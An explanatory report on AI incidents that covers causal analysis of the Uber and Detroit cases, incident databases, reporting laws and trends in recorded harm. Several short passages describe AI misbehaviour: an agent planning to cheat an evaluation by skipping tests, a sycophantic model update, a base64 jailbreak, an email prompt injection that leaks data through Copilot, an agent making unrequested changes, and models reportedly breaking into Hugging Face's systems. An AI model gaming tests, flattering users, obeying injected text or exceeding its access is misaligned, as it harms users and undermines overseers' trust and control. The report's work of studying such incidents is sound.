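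The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Twelve days before the board adopted these findings, KPBS (2019) led its report with the software's failure to recognize a jaywalker and the limits of its braking. Both points were correct, but they did not explain why the operator failed to stop the car.

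The investigation also bears on the prediction that failures will grow with capability, because the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses one error in ten, so that one gets through every 10,000 hours. If engineers make the car five times as reliable, but the operator relaxes and starts to miss half the errors, one still gets through every 10,000 hours.

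Even this unusually complete record is not enough to estimate a useful failure rate. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and one death in that many trips is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. Uber had also changed how it staffed the cars during that period, so the trips were not all made under the same conditions.

Police officers who rely on face recognition can make a similar mistake. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had compared a blurry image from the shop's camera with a database of photographs and returned his driver's license picture. Officers put that picture in a photo lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors later dropped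 the case.

The software returned the wrong man as a candidate, an error that is unavoidable in large searches. If a program wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of ten million photographs will return about 100 wrong people, whether or not the thief's photograph is among those searched. The police made the error far more damaging by treating a lead as an identification. They then "confirmed" it with a witness who compared the same video with a face the software had selected because it resembled the thief's.

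### How classification schemes sort causes

Scott and Yampolskiy code each failure along four dimensions:

- its consequences, from physical injury to cultural change, and whether they fall on individuals, companies or communities
- the human intention behind it: accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen it), negligent (somebody could have), intentional but not malicious, or malicious
- how hard it would have been to prevent, from trivial to impossible
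- the stage at which it entered the product's life, from the original concept to decommissioning

Scott and Yampolskiy code the Uber crash as a physical harm that was negligent, preventable with some difficulty and introduced during testing, though they acknowledge that codes for intention and preventability are partly subjective. Their summary is fair but leaves out the earlier design decision about jaywalkers. They also write that the car dismissed Herzberg as a false positive because reacting to too many of these had made the ride jerky. But the NTSB's timeline shows that the software tracked her until the end and mispredicted her path, and the concern about false alarms explains only the one-second delay in braking. Scott and Yampolskiy published in the same year as the NTSB and relied on an earlier account.

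Other schemes classify causes differently. Sidhu and colleagues describe one called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it misbehave. Each label is marked as known or only potential. A scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogs AI risks, classifies harms by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they occurred before or after deployment. It derives from an earlier classification by Yampolskiy. In Tempe, both a person and an AI caused the harm, so an analyst who has to choose one will leave out part of the explanation.

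Some schemes classify incidents only by the harm done. They would put the Uber crash in the same category as any other fatal collision, which helps to show who gets hurt but gives an engineer little information about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several schemes of both kinds, and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. A count of incidents by cause would therefore cover only those that someone has classified.

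### What a full causal analysis needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method that borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It covers three kinds of cause: choices made in building the system, conditions at the time of use, and the system's errors of observation, understanding, decision or action during the task. Ezell and colleagues use these last four terms for visible behavior and do not assume that the software has a mind like a person's.

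Although the method was designed for agents, it suits the Uber crash well. Discarding Herzberg's earlier positions was a design choice. The disabled Volvo brakes and the distracted operator were conditions of use. The wrong prediction of her path was an error of understanding. Each needs a different remedy, and Uber changed all three after the crash.

Investigators looking for causes of this kind need logs of everything the system received and produced, documentation of how its makers built and changed it, and information about the tools it could use. Public databases have little of this because they draw mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. For example, an analyst working from public information attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records could show whether the cause was something more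 specific, such as the instructions given to human raters during training.

The records may also disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. These limits protect privacy, but if a harm comes to light two months later, there may be no log left to examine.

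Even developers with full access to a system may not be able to explain its failure either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company had its own logs, data and change history, yet could only say that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have" caused the problem in combination. The NTSB could follow Uber's software from one classification to the next because engineers had written explicit rules for each step, whereas training a model produces no comparable set of rules to read.

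### What limited the harm

In each of these cases, the system's task limited what it could do. The photo software could offend people but not arrest them, and COMPAS scored defendants without the power to sentence them. The Uber car could kill, but only near the approved routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The fund's program could sell only a fixed number of contracts. But a system with a narrow task can still risk severe harm, as the Soviet false alarm shows.

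People and safeguards around the systems also limited the harm in some cases. Researchers kept the pneumonia model away from patients, Petrov doubted the satellites, and the exchange paused trading. In Tempe and Detroit, however, the people who were supposed to catch errors missed them or made them worse. Harm also depends on how widely a system is used, not just on how severe each error is. A skewed risk score harms one defendant at a time, but it can do so in every court that buys the product.

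### What recurs in general systems and what is new

Most of these patterns also appear in more general systems. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat on a programming evaluation by skipping the tests, which is again the problem of a stand-in objective. Flattery can arise the same way if developers reward answers that users like instead of correct ones. Unfamiliar inputs still cause failures. Some models refused a harmful request in plain English but complied when the user encoded it in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* trusted a chatbot much as the Detroit police trusted a facial recognition match.

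General systems also fail in ways that narrow systems could not. The Soviet satellites could mistake a cloud for a missile, but nothing they observed could change their task. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide commands in the material. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

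A small change to a chatbot can also affect unrelated tasks. In May 2025, someone modified the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it give a particular response on one political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. If separate narrow systems had handled these tasks, an edit to one would not have affected the others.

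Agents are also less limited by a fixed task. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable.

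## How incident databases are compiled

We need a collection of cases to tell whether failures like these are becoming more common. Most public collections of AI incidents consist of news stories that editors or software have sorted. A few laws also require companies to report certain incidents to a government agency. Each method misses different events, so the share of incidents recorded differs between them.

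### One event, from news story to entry

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of it from the media, and the opening file of its investigation lists one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. On December 4, Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025) gave Texas officials' count of such passes since the start of the school year.

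The Reuters story became the first report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1300*. Anyone can send the database a link through an online form, which asks for the story's title, author, publication date and full text. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event and decides whether it belongs there. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
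- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did that system help to produce the event?
- Did somebody suffer harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An event can count as an incident even if the AI system was not the main cause, but the system must have contributed to the harm. If a company gathers employee data to train an AI and exposes the data through ordinary lapses in access control, the event does not count, because no AI contributed to the exposure. A small harm can count, such as a court filing with invented citations, even if the lawyers later correct it. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people does not count unless it causes something worse than inconvenience. An unsafe maneuver by a self-driving car usually counts even without a crash, as the school-bus passes did.

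The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor marks unconfirmed claims with words such as "reportedly", because the database records public allegations and does not investigate them.

One incident can have many reports. USA Today and the website BGR published stories about Waymo's recall that were later added to Incident 1300, because a recall that follows an event is not a new event. By 2021, Incident 3 had 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, according to McGregor.

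One incident can also cover many events. Incident 1300 covers all of the Texas passes, which numbered at least 19. The database calls such repeats "variants", meaning separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors group variants under the first incident because numbering every repeat separately would soon use up their time. They can make an exception if the repeats differ in an important way, such as who was involved or how institutions responded. An analyst could therefore count one incident, three reports or at least 19 illegal passes from the same page.

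The entry's date, December 4, is also misleading because it is the day of the Reuters story, and the passes had begun months earlier. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to use the date when harm first occurred, and a publication date only as a last resort. A chart that used the recorded date would put the whole series in December.

Software labeled the incident as unintentional, caused by the AI, and due to a "lack of capability or robustness". In a later incident in the same series, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. These findings are preliminary,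 but a person clearly contributed to the car passing the bus.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Those vehicles fall outside the scope of AI incident databases, so the databases can't show whether Waymo's cars break this law more often than human drivers do.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details. All three are uncertain in Incident 1300, even though a school district, two federal agencies and several news outlets have looked into it.

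### What the database took from aviation and computer security

McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation records. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. The US records combine searchable facts, such as aircraft type and weather, with investigators' findings about the aircraft and the people involved.

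The AI Incident Database takes its numbering system from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software weaknesses that had 141,076 entries in 2020. Each weakness in CVE has one number that everybody uses, so other groups can attach severity scores or research to it. The AI Incident Database's numbers likewise link several classification schemes to the same incidents.

The resemblance to aviation is limited because crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, while the AI database's editors depend on what other people publish. The AI database also differs from CVE, which assigns numbers to software weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. These weaknesses are hazards rather than incidents, and the AI database records hazards separately as "issues".

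Aviation also has settled definitions, whereas the AI Incident Database uses rules that its editors expand as they meet new kinds of cases. That suits a technology that keeps changing, but an event that editors would have rejected one year could qualify a few years later.

### Delay, and the Kosovo cluster

Some events reach the AI Incident Database within days. On November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and the crash was on the database's front page by the middle of the month. The same page listed a Taiwanese romance scam that had begun in 2022 and led to indictments on September 2, 2026.

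Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that the database added in May, June and July 2026. Sorting them by incident date shows how long the delays can be:

| Incident date | Number added in May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Fewer than four in ten of the new entries describe events from those three months. The count for any recent period is therefore too low at first and rises as editors catch up. Comparing last year with the year before may understate a real increase unless the comparison allows for this delay.

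Editors' choices also shape the record. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, the database's lead editor, says reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted him to look closely at the local press. He then worked backward to collect earlier cases that foreign media had mostly ignored. Six of the 15 incidents date from 2025, so his search in 2026 raised the total for 2025.

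The search also affected the totals by subject. Atherton's roundup puts 25 incidents under political and civic influence operations, and 14 of them are from Kosovo. Without the search, the category would have had 11 entries, and scams would have outnumbered influence operations by more than two to one. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The 15 Kosovo incidents were real and not exaggerated. Local journalists had reported them, but the database missed them until somebody looked. A similar search in another country might turn up just as many. If so, Kosovo's total mainly shows that the database is still missing incidents from places no editor has searched.

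### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* replaces most of this editing with software. It takes articles from Event Registry, a service that collects news from around the world, and groups those that seem to cover the same event. It then summarizes each event, labels it as an incident or a hazard, and gives a reason for the label. In mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,600 entries. Two months later, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached only 1828.

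The monitor's definition is broad. As Sidhu and colleagues report, the OECD counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

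An event can meet this definition even if the AI did what its users wanted. The 20 newest entries in mid-September 2026 include Russian drones with AI targeting that attacked Ukraine, and a Ukrainian naval drone that destroyed a Russian one. The weapons apparently worked, but the software labeled both events as incidents because AI had helped to destroy property.

Nine of those 20 entries are hazards, all based on warnings, worries or calls to slow down. In one, China's minister of state security warned about foreign spies using AI. In another, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, wrote that AI could undermine human understanding of their subject. The monitor's total therefore depends partly on how much public figures talk about AI, since several speeches about the same danger can be counted as several hazards.

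The distinction between a hazard and an incident can also be hard to defend. When researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters with their ballots, the monitor labeled it an incident, on the grounds that the demonstration had made the harm real. Atherton and McGregor would normally treat such a demonstration as an issue unless someone had used the flaw against actual voters.

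Software that groups articles can also combine separate events into one entry. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025) covers the Atlanta school-bus pass along with complaints about noisy Waymo cars in San Francisco. The software sometimes splits one event into more than one entry. On September 12, 2026, the monitor created two entries about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backing a slowdown in AI development. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the OECD's monitor than in the AI Incident Database. When they searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

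Some entries involve little or no harm from AI. The OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026) describes a bus that hit two people while a person was driving it. The AI had detected pedestrians ahead, and the bus had then switched to manual control. The OECD's *JR East to Trial Level 4 Autonomous Buses on Kesennuma Line BRT* (2026) describes a trial that had not started yet.

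The monitor can still find cases that a small team would miss, because it doesn't depend on whether an editor has time to search the press in a particular country. But its raw total is a poor measure of harm until somebody removes the duplicates, warnings and plans.

### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. It accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm, so it includes some events that the OECD would call hazards. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* lists AIAAIC among five similar databases and notes that they rely mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers to enter the data, and unsteady donations.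 If a database loses its volunteers for several months, its count of incidents may fall even if AI has not become safer.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. A language model classifies the incidents in two steps, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The model first summarizes the reports, lists the harms and classifies the cause. It then rates the severity of the harms in ten categories, such as physical injury and financial loss. The second step uses only the list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings.

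Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Mylius advised readers to treat any trends in the data as illustrative until further checks were complete.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. Eight language models classified the same incidents. For severity, the researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

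**kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

The formula squares the size of each disagreement, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The two human reviewers scored 0.31, so their disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would produce.

Several models matched or beat that score when the researchers compared the models' answers with the agreed ones. This is less impressive because the human score was so low, which also means that replacing the software with people would not make severity ratings reliable. The reviewers had to discuss their differences to settle them, and nobody can do that for every incident in a large database.

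The models did better on causes, where all of them scored well above the human level. They were worst at assigning incidents a risk level under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on every classification. But they had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. They plan to test it on other incidents and to reclassify the whole database.

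### Events that never reach the news

Because these databases rely on published reports, they reflect what the press chooses to cover. Atherton and McGregor say that their database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, English-language reporting and spectacular events, and underrepresents incidents that affect marginalized groups, happen inside private organizations or look like routine administration. The press is likely to report on a robot that kicks a child at a public show. But if a benefits office's software wrongly rejects one application in fifty, reporters may never hear about it because each applicant assumes the decision was correct.

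Editors can reduce this skew by looking beyond the news. The entry on the Toyooka bus crash came from a notice on the city's website, and other entries from November 2026 came from a New York hospital's letter to patients and a warning by the Slovenian medical chamber. But institutions publish such notices only when they choose to or have a duty to.

AI companies see far more failures than they publish. They run software that scans conversations for harmful content, and they review logs for problems the software missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Those incidents were problems in running the service and did not necessarily harm anyone, but the study suggests that a company can detect many problems before any customer complains. Outsiders depend on what companies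 choose to release, such as OpenAI's figures on conversations about self-harm.

Differences in publicity can distort comparisons between companies. A well-known company attracts more reporters, so its failures are more likely to appear in a database. A company that publishes its own failures may also look worse than a rival that keeps them private.

### Reporting required by law

A reporting law can reduce these biases by making companies report every event of a certain kind, whether or not it interests journalists. The main laws differ in which events they cover and how much of the reported information the public can see.

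| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules for self-driving tests | Companies testing on public roads | Collisions that cause injury, death or property damage | 10 days | Individual reports |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems | Crashes above set thresholds | 5 days for the most serious | Crash data, with some details withheld |
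| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems; providers of the most powerful general models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No individual reports |

California's testing rules, which date from 2014, require companies to report even a scraped bumper, so the reports are a good check on how many collisions the news databases miss. The federal order dates from 2021. A revision in June 2025 gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that cause a death or a hospital visit. It also set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of driverless cars.

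Both rules are about crashes, so they don't apply to a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. The bus in the NTSB's Austin case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. A school district without such cameras might never have known how many cars had passed its buses.

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of AI but sets a higher bar for harm. A serious incident must lead to one of the following:

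- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues give deadlines of two days for the infrastructure cases, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest. The duties for the most powerful general models began in August 2025. Under the Act, those for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

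National authorities receive the reports on high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office receives those on general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine the reports or publish them. Researchers would therefore lack a European count of AI incidents even if everyone complied with the reporting rules.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as only a handful of companies. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of event:

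- tampering with, theft of or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last category, deception, is unusual because it requires no harm, though it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted California's definition in a law that takes effect in 2027. California will publish anonymized summaries from 2027 but not the individual reports. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had made reporting of AI incidents as such compulsory.

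These thresholds leave out events that many people would want to know about. Atherton's roundup lists a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, reportedly broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic, SB 53 would require a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes. The break-in is publicly recorded as Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database, which can include incidents that no law requires anyone to report, as long as someone discloses them.

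## Whether incidents are becoming more frequent

Recorded AI incidents have multiplied since 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's automated monitor, which accepts many more kinds of story, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month.

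That growth could come from more use of AI, more incidents per use, or more complete reporting. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Atherton attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny.

### Incidents added and incidents that happened

The AI Incident Database gives each new incident the next number in sequence, so the numbers show how quickly editors are adding cases.

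| Period | Incidents added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 |

The rows through July 2026 come from Atherton's quarterly roundups, and the last row comes from the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November. The pace of additions rose by roughly 75% over about a year.

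Many of the newly added incidents are old. Of the 109 added from February to April 2026, 45 happened in those three months, 17 in January, and 47 in earlier years. Before the similar search in Kosovo, Atherton searched news sources in Southeastern Europe and found Croatian and Bulgarian scam advertisements from 2023 and 2024.

Sorting incidents by the date they happened creates the opposite problem, because counts for recent months are still incomplete. The two roundups that cover February to July 2026 list 153 incidents dated January to July 2026, or about 22 a month. Stanford's total for 2025 works out to 30 a month, an apparent fall of more than a quarter. But the 153 exclude any January incidents among the 108 that Atherton lists for the previous quarter, and editors will keep finding cases from 2026 for years. Between February and July 2026, they added 74 incidents dated 2025.

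A fair comparison would set the 2026 incidents known by July 2026 against the 2025 incidents known by July 2025. For 2024 and 2025, only a rougher comparison is available. Booth reports that the first ten months of 2025 produced more incidents than all of 2024, even though editors had had much longer to collect the 2024 cases, so delays in recording incidents don't explain the rise. The evidence for 2026 doesn't yet support a conclusion either way.

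### Incidents as a share of AI news

One way to adjust for media attention is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. By September 2026, the OECD had stated on the monitor's home page that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news".

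The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the denominator as the number of news events involving AI that the monitor receives from Event Registry.

This calculation corrects for changes in press attention. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, they will probably find more incidents even if AI hasn't changed. But they will also publish more AI stories overall, so the share should stay about the same. A stable share is therefore evidence that growing press attention explains much of the rise in the count.

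The share of AI news events that are incidents is weak evidence about safety, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. A stock-market boom, an election or a lawsuit between two AI companies can produce thousands of stories without anyone using AI more. Suppose the news contains 10,000 AI events one year, of which 300 are incidents, and 20,000 the next year, of which 500 are incidents. The share falls from 3 percent to 2.5 percent regardless of how much use grew. But recorded incidents per use rose by 39 percent if use grew by 20 percent, and fell by 44 percent if use tripled.

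Editors' interest in a subject also changes over time. The first lawyer to cite cases invented by a chatbot made headlines around the world, but reporters may stop covering such incidents once they become common. Their share of the news would then fall even as they happened more often. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing relative to others, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. The overall share can therefore stay nearly the same even when the topics the press covers change a lot.

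### A check against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press reports with a more complete record, because California requires companies that test them to report their collisions and annual mileage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks crashes. McGregor, who introduced the database, co-wrote the paper, so the team had no obvious reason to make the database look unreliable.

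Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from the study of epidemics, where officials have to act on late and incomplete case counts. They proposed six phases for any type of AI incident:

- no known cases
- rare cases
- rapid growth without effective controls
- a steady high level without effective controls
- a steady but lower level, with controls in place
- rare cases because controls are working

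They correct the count for reporting delays, divide it by a measure of use where one exists, and allow for surges in media attention. They then assign a phase based on how high the result is and whether it is rising.

The database supplied 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. In the years that both sources cover, it recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California's records had up to 22 collisions a month. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database's press series by up to six months to allow for delay raised the correlation to 0.199 at most and never made it statistically significant.

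The phases matched poorly too. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. That gives a kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for severity ratings, of 0.062:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the method assigned it the phase "no known cases" in those months. California's records had collisions in every month and never received that label, so the two sources were certain to disagree in all 46. They agreed in only 13 of the other 39 months, which is still poor. The paper also contains an error, since it dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85.

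California's rules cover even scraped bumpers, which reporters have little reason to write about, so a press-based database could miss most collisions and still include nearly every serious one. But it can't show whether collisions in general are becoming more or less common. Abraham and colleagues also searched both series for lasting changes in level. They found five in the state's records, and only two of these appeared in the press series.

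If press reports track crashes this poorly in a field that reporters follow closely, they are unlikely to track failures any better when nobody officially counts them, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice.

### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by the distance driven, using mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the number of incidents was almost flat, with a slope of −0.007 a month, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period.

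The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a trend at least this steep, upward or downward, about 27 percent of the time. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit an unchanged rate.

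Another weakness is that the calculation appears to use the press-based incidents, which Abraham and colleagues had just shown to be a poor guide to collisions. They estimate that the amount of self-driving grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade, yet the database never had more than a handful of incidents a month. The cars may have become much safer per mile, but reporters may also have lost interest in minor mishaps once the cars became familiar. Dividing the number of collisions in California's mandatory reports by the same mileage would remove most of that doubt.

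Even then, a collision rate measures failures only roughly, because a person may have driven into a self-driving car that was behaving correctly. Driving conditions also change as companies move from quiet streets to busy ones or remove the safety driver, so a flat rate on harder roads could mean that the cars have improved.

Companies that operate driverless cars also publish their own mileage and incident rates. Abraham and colleagues left these out because they wanted to see how much an expert could learn from press reports alone. A company has the most detailed data on its own cars, but it has a commercial interest in the result and can choose which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare its cars with. Its figures are most useful when outsiders can check them against mandatory reports.

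Because the statistics alone performed so poorly, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts interpret the data. In their own example, they reason that companies seeking a profit will avoid making their cars less safe, so the number of incidents must depend mainly on miles driven. Having assumed this, they can't use the example to test whether cars are becoming more dangerous. From the press reports they identify three turning points, which are useful to a regulator but mark changes in how much companies were driving: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the start of Cruise's service there in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

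The car evidence counts slightly against Yampolskiy's prediction. Self-driving systems became far more capable over the decade, with no sign in these figures that incidents per mile increased. A clear fall would be stronger evidence against the prediction, but Abraham and colleagues did not find one.

### The lasting rise in deepfakes

By contrast, Abraham and colleagues found hardly any deepfake incidents until the end of 2022, then a surge in 2023. They examined 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

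Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure indirectly. They took eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counted how many users had given each one a star, which works like a bookmark. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for programs falling out of use. To allow for media attention, they used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked at how far the incident count was above or below the number predicted from these two measures.

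This adjusted figure jumped in March 2022, well before the surge in the raw count, and stayed high for the 43 months to the end of the data, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above its mean. The jump remained when the researchers changed how quickly stars lost their weight and how large a change had to be for the method to detect it.

Those checks varied how the method treated GitHub stars, but all of them relied on stars. Most people who make a deepfake today don't need GitHub, because they can use an app or a website. If such services spread quickly after 2022, the stars would understate use, and growth in use would look like growth in incidents per use. There is good evidence that deepfake incidents became more common and stayed common, but only weak evidence that deepfake tools now lead to more harm per use.

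The phase labels also required judgment. Under the six-phase scheme, the period since March 2022 would count as having controls in place, partly because the adjusted figure was gradually falling. Abraham and colleagues rejected that label because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing deepfake harm overall.

One explanation for the contrast between deepfakes and self-driving cars is who controls the technology. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests, regulators investigated, and recorded incidents returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Nobody can withdraw deepfake software in this way, because anonymous users around the world already have copies. On this account, incidents come in waves when a few identifiable companies can stop them, but tend to persist when anyone with a computer can cause them.

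### More deliberate harm, a smaller share of failures

Deepfakes are part of a broader change in what the AI Incident Database contains. MIT's tracker found several shifts in causes between 2021 and 2025:

- The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.
- The share that somebody caused on purpose rose every year.
- The share caused by people rather than by AI also rose every year.
- The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year.

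Incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. MIT advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative.

The same classifications, as Booth describes them, show reports of malicious use growing eightfold since 2022, faster than any other category. Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems reported most often. Since then, reports involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of harmful relationships between people and chatbots rose.

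The number of failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If a database has 60 failures among 100 incidents one year and 120 among 360 a few years later, the number of failures has doubled while their share has dropped from 60 percent to 33 percent. The change in causes shows that deliberate harm has grown faster than failures in this record, but not whether failures have become more or less common.

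The 2016 prediction was based on a list that excluded deliberate acts, so citing the rise from 233 to 362 incidents as proof of it means relying on a list that includes them. In the two roundups for February to July 2026, 113 of the 257 incidents (44 percent) are in the categories for scams, influence operations and sexual deepfakes. Most of these would be ineligible under the 2016 rules. The exact percentage is unreliable because Atherton's regional searches turned up many scams and political fakes, but removing deliberate acts would clearly shrink the total.

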